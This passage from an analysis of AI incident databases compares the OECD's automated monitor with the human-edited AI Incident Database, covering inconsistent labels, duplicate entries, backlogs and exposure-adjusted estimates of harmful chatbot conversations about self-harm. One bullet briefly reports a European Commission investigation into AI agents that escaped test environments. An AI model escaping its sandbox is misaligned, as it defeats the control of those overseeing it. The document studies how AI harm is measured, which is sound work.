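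The choice of labels is inconsistent even for very similar events. In autumn 2026 the monitor listed four cases of people in South Korea using AI to cheat in exams:

| Date of entry | Case | Harm labels |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Smart glasses in a national technical exam | Reputational, public interest |
| 9 November | Smart glasses in school exams | Reputational |
| 26 November | Smart glasses and earpieces in language exams | Public interest, human or fundamental rights, reputational |
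| 5 December | Hidden camera and AI in school exams | Public interest |

The harm is much the same each time, but no two entries have the same set of labels. A rise in recorded "public interest" harm could therefore come from the model assigning that label more often. The 2024 definitions allow this because they don't specify which label applies to unfairness in an exam.

Industry labels can mislead in a different way, by grouping unrelated events. When Qantas, the Australian airline, planned to cut 850 corporate jobs and move work to India, the monitor put the entry under "Mobility and autonomous vehicles". An airline does belong to the mobility sector, but someone using that label to study self-driving cars would also count these planned office job cuts.

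### Countries

In the Fordham sample, 48% of incidents occurred in the United States. An older system collected them only from English-language news, whereas Stanford HAI describes the current system as multilingual. If the US share has fallen, the added languages could explain it without any change in where AI causes harm. Seven of the first 18 entries in the list on 6 December were listed under the United States, but that sample is too small to show a trend.

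Events that cross borders pose a further difficulty, because each entry in the list shows one country or none. In October 2026, a hacking group linked to China used an AI tool against hundreds of organizations around the world, including an American IT company and more than 16 Korean financial institutions, but the OECD lists the event only under Korea. It lists the December warning about human extinction under the United Kingdom, although the warning concerns everyone.

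Errors distort the counts most for countries with few entries. The misplaced story about Microsoft's emissions would hardly have changed the American total, but it was half of the older system's entries for Slovenia.

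## What inspection and comparison with curated databases show

The OECD hasn't published error rates for the monitor's current method, but outsiders can read individual entries and compare the monitor with the human-edited AI Incident Database (AIID).

### How the AI Incident Database works

The AIID launched in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing, an academic paper or a social media post. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one or falls outside the scope. Mengesha and colleagues found that the AIID had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some use keyword alerts or search in other languages. The AIID's coverage therefore depends on what a fairly small group of people reads.

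The AI Incident Database's editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Near misses therefore count as incidents, whereas the OECD counts them as hazards. The editors put harm that has yet to occur or be detected in a separate category, "issues". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to align this category with the OECD's hazards.

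Human editors also struggle to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, and many children went into foster care. It's unclear when the harm began or ended, and the scandal could count as one incident or as one for each family. The editors have proposed listing very similar failures as "variants" of a known incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists how to count repeated failures as an unsolved problem. The AIID is a useful check on the monitor, but its total is not the true number of incidents either.

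### Ten times the entries, similar growth

Stanford HAI reports 362 AIID incidents for 2025. The OECD's average of 324 a month comes to roughly 3,900 entries for the same year, or almost 11 times as many. Part of that gap may come from hazards, if the OECD's average includes them. In spring 2026 the monitor had about ten times as many entries as the AIID if its hazards are counted, and about six times as many if they are not.

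The growth rates are much closer. The privacy software company Surfshark (2023) counted 91 AIID incidents for 2022. The AIID count grew fourfold, from 91 to 362, compared with 3.5-fold growth in the OECD's averages.

The fourfold figure is uncertain because the AIID's editors keep adding older events. Stanford HAI gives 233 incidents for 2024, but The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) gives 265 as of July 2025. TechRound (2026) reported 346 incidents for 2025, and Stanford HAI later reported 362. Surfshark collected its data in June 2023, so the 2022 figure has probably risen since.

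Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that AIID incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. At that rate, the 2024 count of 265 implies about 118 incidents in 2022, and only about threefold growth from 2022 to 2025. But editors have had years to add incidents to the 2022 count, while the 2025 count is still incomplete. The monitor's 3.5-fold growth falls between the two estimates.

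A database with human editors has grown about as fast as the monitor since 2022, which suggests that duplicates and false entries can't explain most of the monitor's overall growth. The similar growth is weaker evidence that harm grew at that rate. Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases draw on substantially overlapping sources, and Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told Booth that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny. More newspaper coverage of AI failures would raise both counts even if the number of failures stayed constant.

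Research on harm to workers found a similar gap in level. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found 600 incidents in the monitor that affected workers, and 57 labour-related incidents in the AIID. But the two searches were quite different:

- The 600 came from a search of the monitor for US entries from January 2023 to August 2024 that its software had labelled as affecting "workers". Of these, 35% were future threats, compared with 25% in the monitor as a whole.
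- The 57 came from all 721 incidents then in the AIID, with no limit on country or year. Ledford searched for terms such as "hiring" and "worker death", then classified the results by hand and excluded speculative harms.

The monitor's count falls from 600 to about 390 when future threats are excluded. The "workers" label also covers people who build AI systems, and the data predate the OECD's change of method in November 2024. The tenfold gap is therefore a poor guide to how many labour harms either database missed. Ledford concluded that neither database was detailed or reliable enough to support comprehensive policy on protecting workers.

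### Batches and backlogs

The monitor's software adds entries every day, while editors add entries to the AI Incident Database when they have time. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) listed 101 new incident IDs for August to October 2025. The February 2026 roundup listed 108 for November 2025 to January 2026, and the August 2026 roundup listed 148 for May to July 2026.

More than half of the 148 incidents happened before May 2026, including one from 2021, so the increase to 148 doesn't mean that harm rose by a third or more. At least 15 concern Kosovo. After seeing reports of AI-generated media around an election there, Atherton worked backwards through the local press to find earlier cases. The roundup warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

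The AIID dates harm better than the monitor does, because it records when the event happened as well as when editors added it. In September 2026 it added a 2024 knife attack in Zurich, which was back in the news because of the trial. The attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan it. In the monitor, coverage of the trial could add to the count for 2026 instead of 2024. The drawback is that the AIID's figures for the latest year are always incomplete.

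### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues compared the databases on one type of harm. They wanted to know how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when US users seek support. They searched both databases for 2024 and 2025, then estimated the number of such conversations from other data.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
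| Matching entries in the monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
| Individual cases among them | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Matching incidents in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |

Most of the monitor's matches were reports of actual self-harm or the lawsuits that followed, or composite reports about how chatbots respond to people at risk. Removing duplicates and composite reports left only 4 of the 85 entries. The AIID's 12 matches for 2025 included three composite reports and three safety tests in which researchers provoked harmful answers.

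Duplication distorts a trend only if its rate changes, and here the rate seems to have risen. The monitor had eight matching entries for its one individual case in 2024, and about 26 for each case in 2025. Those ratios are based on four cases, so they can't be applied to the whole monitor, but they show how far entries can outnumber distinct events when newspapers take up a subject.

Although the AIID is far smaller than the monitor, it also had more individual cases for 2025. The searches weren't identical, and the AIID's six cases include suicidal thoughts as well as physical self-harm. Still, the monitor's larger number of entries doesn't guarantee that it finds more of the distinct cases.

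### Adjusting for exposure

The last two rows of the table are an attempt to separate more dangerous chatbots from more widely used ones. Exposure here means the number of conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues found no complete data on these conversations, so they combined several partial sources:

1. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, who rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.
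2. About 18% of these users were in the United States. Scaling up by ChatGPT's share of traffic to AI platforms gave 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every chatbot and both years gave the 4 million and 12 million conversations.
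4. From OpenAI's tests of its models, the researchers estimated that 60% of responses in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave the 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations.

The harmful share therefore fell from about 60% to a third. On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the number of harmful conversations still rose because use grew faster than safety improved.

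The result depends heavily on OpenAI's figures. The researchers assume that other companies' users and models resemble OpenAI's, although OpenAI's share of use was falling. They also treat all ages alike, even though many of the best-known suicides involved teenagers, who are drawn to companion apps that tend to agree with them. They rate their confidence as medium. In their simulation, exposure rose and harm per conversation fell in 59% of runs. In another 10%, harm per conversation rose and exposure did not fall. The other 32% could not be classified.

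Annual totals also don't show the reversal within 2025. With the same inputs, the estimated number of harmful conversations was roughly 130,000 in January 2024, rose much higher by mid-2025, and was back to about 130,000 in December 2025. The monitor's raw matches rose almost tenfold in a year when the estimated harm per conversation nearly halved, so they are not a reliable measure of how harmful chatbots are.

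This does not mean that deaths fell, since a "harmful conversation" is one with a bad response, whether or not anyone is later hurt. The method also does not work for every kind of harm. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they use AI and failed attacks usually go unreported.

### Twenty entries from December 2026

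On 6 December 2026, the newest 20 entries on the OECD's list covered two days. Their AI-written rationales classify 8 as incidents and 12 as hazards.

Five of the 12 hazards are about the same fear, that AI could break widely used encryption. One is about Google and Mozilla dropping an encryption standard after a warning from the US National Security Agency. Another covers the cost of upgrades at banks, and a third covers a $10 million research fund set up by Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The other two are duplicates, both about a Bitcoin sell-off that took the price below $50,000. The first three are separate events, but all are responses to the same possible harm.

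Another three hazards are public warnings from the head of the British intelligence service MI6, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Bill Gates. The OECD's definition of a hazard is loose enough to include them.

Of the eight incidents, only two clearly describe one event in which somebody's use of AI did harm: a case of exam cheating in South Korea, and a Vietnamese fabric seller who used ChatGPT to copy a designer's work. The other six are harder to justify as separate incidents:

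- The rationale for the foiled Taiwanese romance scam acknowledges that the harm was "narrowly averted", which makes the case a hazard under the OECD's rules, though the AIID would count it as an incident.
- The entries on phishing in Hungary and fraud in Brazil are composite reports.
- An entry on insider trading in China is about new rules against a general practice.
- The European Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped from test environments. This is a follow-up to earlier events, which the monitor's "Complementary Information" class is supposed to cover.
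- US officials allegedly obstructed investigations into the smuggling of Nvidia chips. No AI system's development, use or malfunction caused the alleged harm.

Some of these entries still describe serious harm. The composite report on fraud in Brazil is reasonable evidence that a lot of harm is occurring, even though it is poor evidence of one more event. Excluding it would leave out the victims unless the monitor had entries for their individual cases.

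In the OECD's list from early May 2026, the monitor mislabelled an entry about AI-powered cameras that had spotted wildfires early in Arizona and Colorado. It called this an AI incident because the technology had "directly prevented harm". It also mislabelled as a hazard an entry whose summary describes a targeting error that reportedly killed more than 160 civilians in Iran. The rationale for the hazard label covers only a contract for detecting underwater mines, which also had its own entry.

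These examples show what kinds of error occur, but not how common they are. Twenty entries from two days are not a random sample, one story about encryption dominated the news at the time, and the OECD may later merge or relabel some of the entries.

### What raises, smooths and lowers the count

Three of these problems inflate the count: splitting one event into several entries, including composite reports, and treating warnings as hazards. They also tend to increase when a subject becomes popular with newspapers, so they can make the count appear to grow faster than it should.

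Other features affect only how steady the series looks. The monitor adds entries daily, so it avoids the jumps that occur when AIID editors work through a backlog. Moving averages, such as Stanford HAI's, smooth the line further and hide peaks like the one in January 2026. A steady supply of duplicates would also produce a smooth line, so a smooth line isn't necessarily more accurate.

The count leaves out harm that no newspaper reports. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps before an incident can enter a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the definition of an incident. If half of the remaining cases were lost at each step, fewer than 2% would enter the database.

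The monitor is more likely to miss some kinds of incidents than others. It will almost certainly include a chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral in the United States. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring program that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Applicants may never learn why they were refused, and the lender may replace the program before anyone notices the pattern.

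News selection also affects which sectors look dangerous. Ledford found that the monitor's entries about workers were concentrated in arts and entertainment, at a time when Hollywood strikes had brought heavy coverage of AI. Actors are easier for journalists to write about than warehouse staff, regardless of which group faces more harm.

News selection can also change over time. The first voice-cloning scam in a city may make the front page, while the five-hundredth may get no coverage. The count could then level off while the harm continued to grow, so it would understate the harm, whereas duplicates overstate it.

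### Is the count a lower bound?

Mengesha and colleagues defend using such databases despite these faults. They argue that because so much AI harm goes unreported, even a database with some duplicates probably gives a "reasonable lower bound" for most types of harm.

In their own example, the monitor's 77 entries for 2025 are far fewer than the estimated 4 million harmful conversations, so the lower bound would hold even if every entry were counted ten times. It should also hold for common scams and sexual deepfakes, most of which never make the news.

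The argument is less secure for rare, conspicuous harm. Suppose driverless taxis kill four people in a year and every death makes the news. If the monitor has three entries for each death, covering the crash, the lawsuit and the verdict, its count of 12 is above the true number. The 77 entries have the same weakness as a count of people hurt, because they contain only three individual cases. More than 77 people may well have been hurt, but the entries can't establish that. Counting distinct, confirmed cases gives a lower but much safer bound. Hazards can't count toward a bound on harm, because by definition the harm hasn't happened.

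Even a valid lower bound reveals little about the trend. If AI causes 10,000 injuries every year and newspapers report 100 of them in the first year and 350 in the second, both counts are correct lower bounds, but the count rises 3.5-fold while the number of injuries stays the same.
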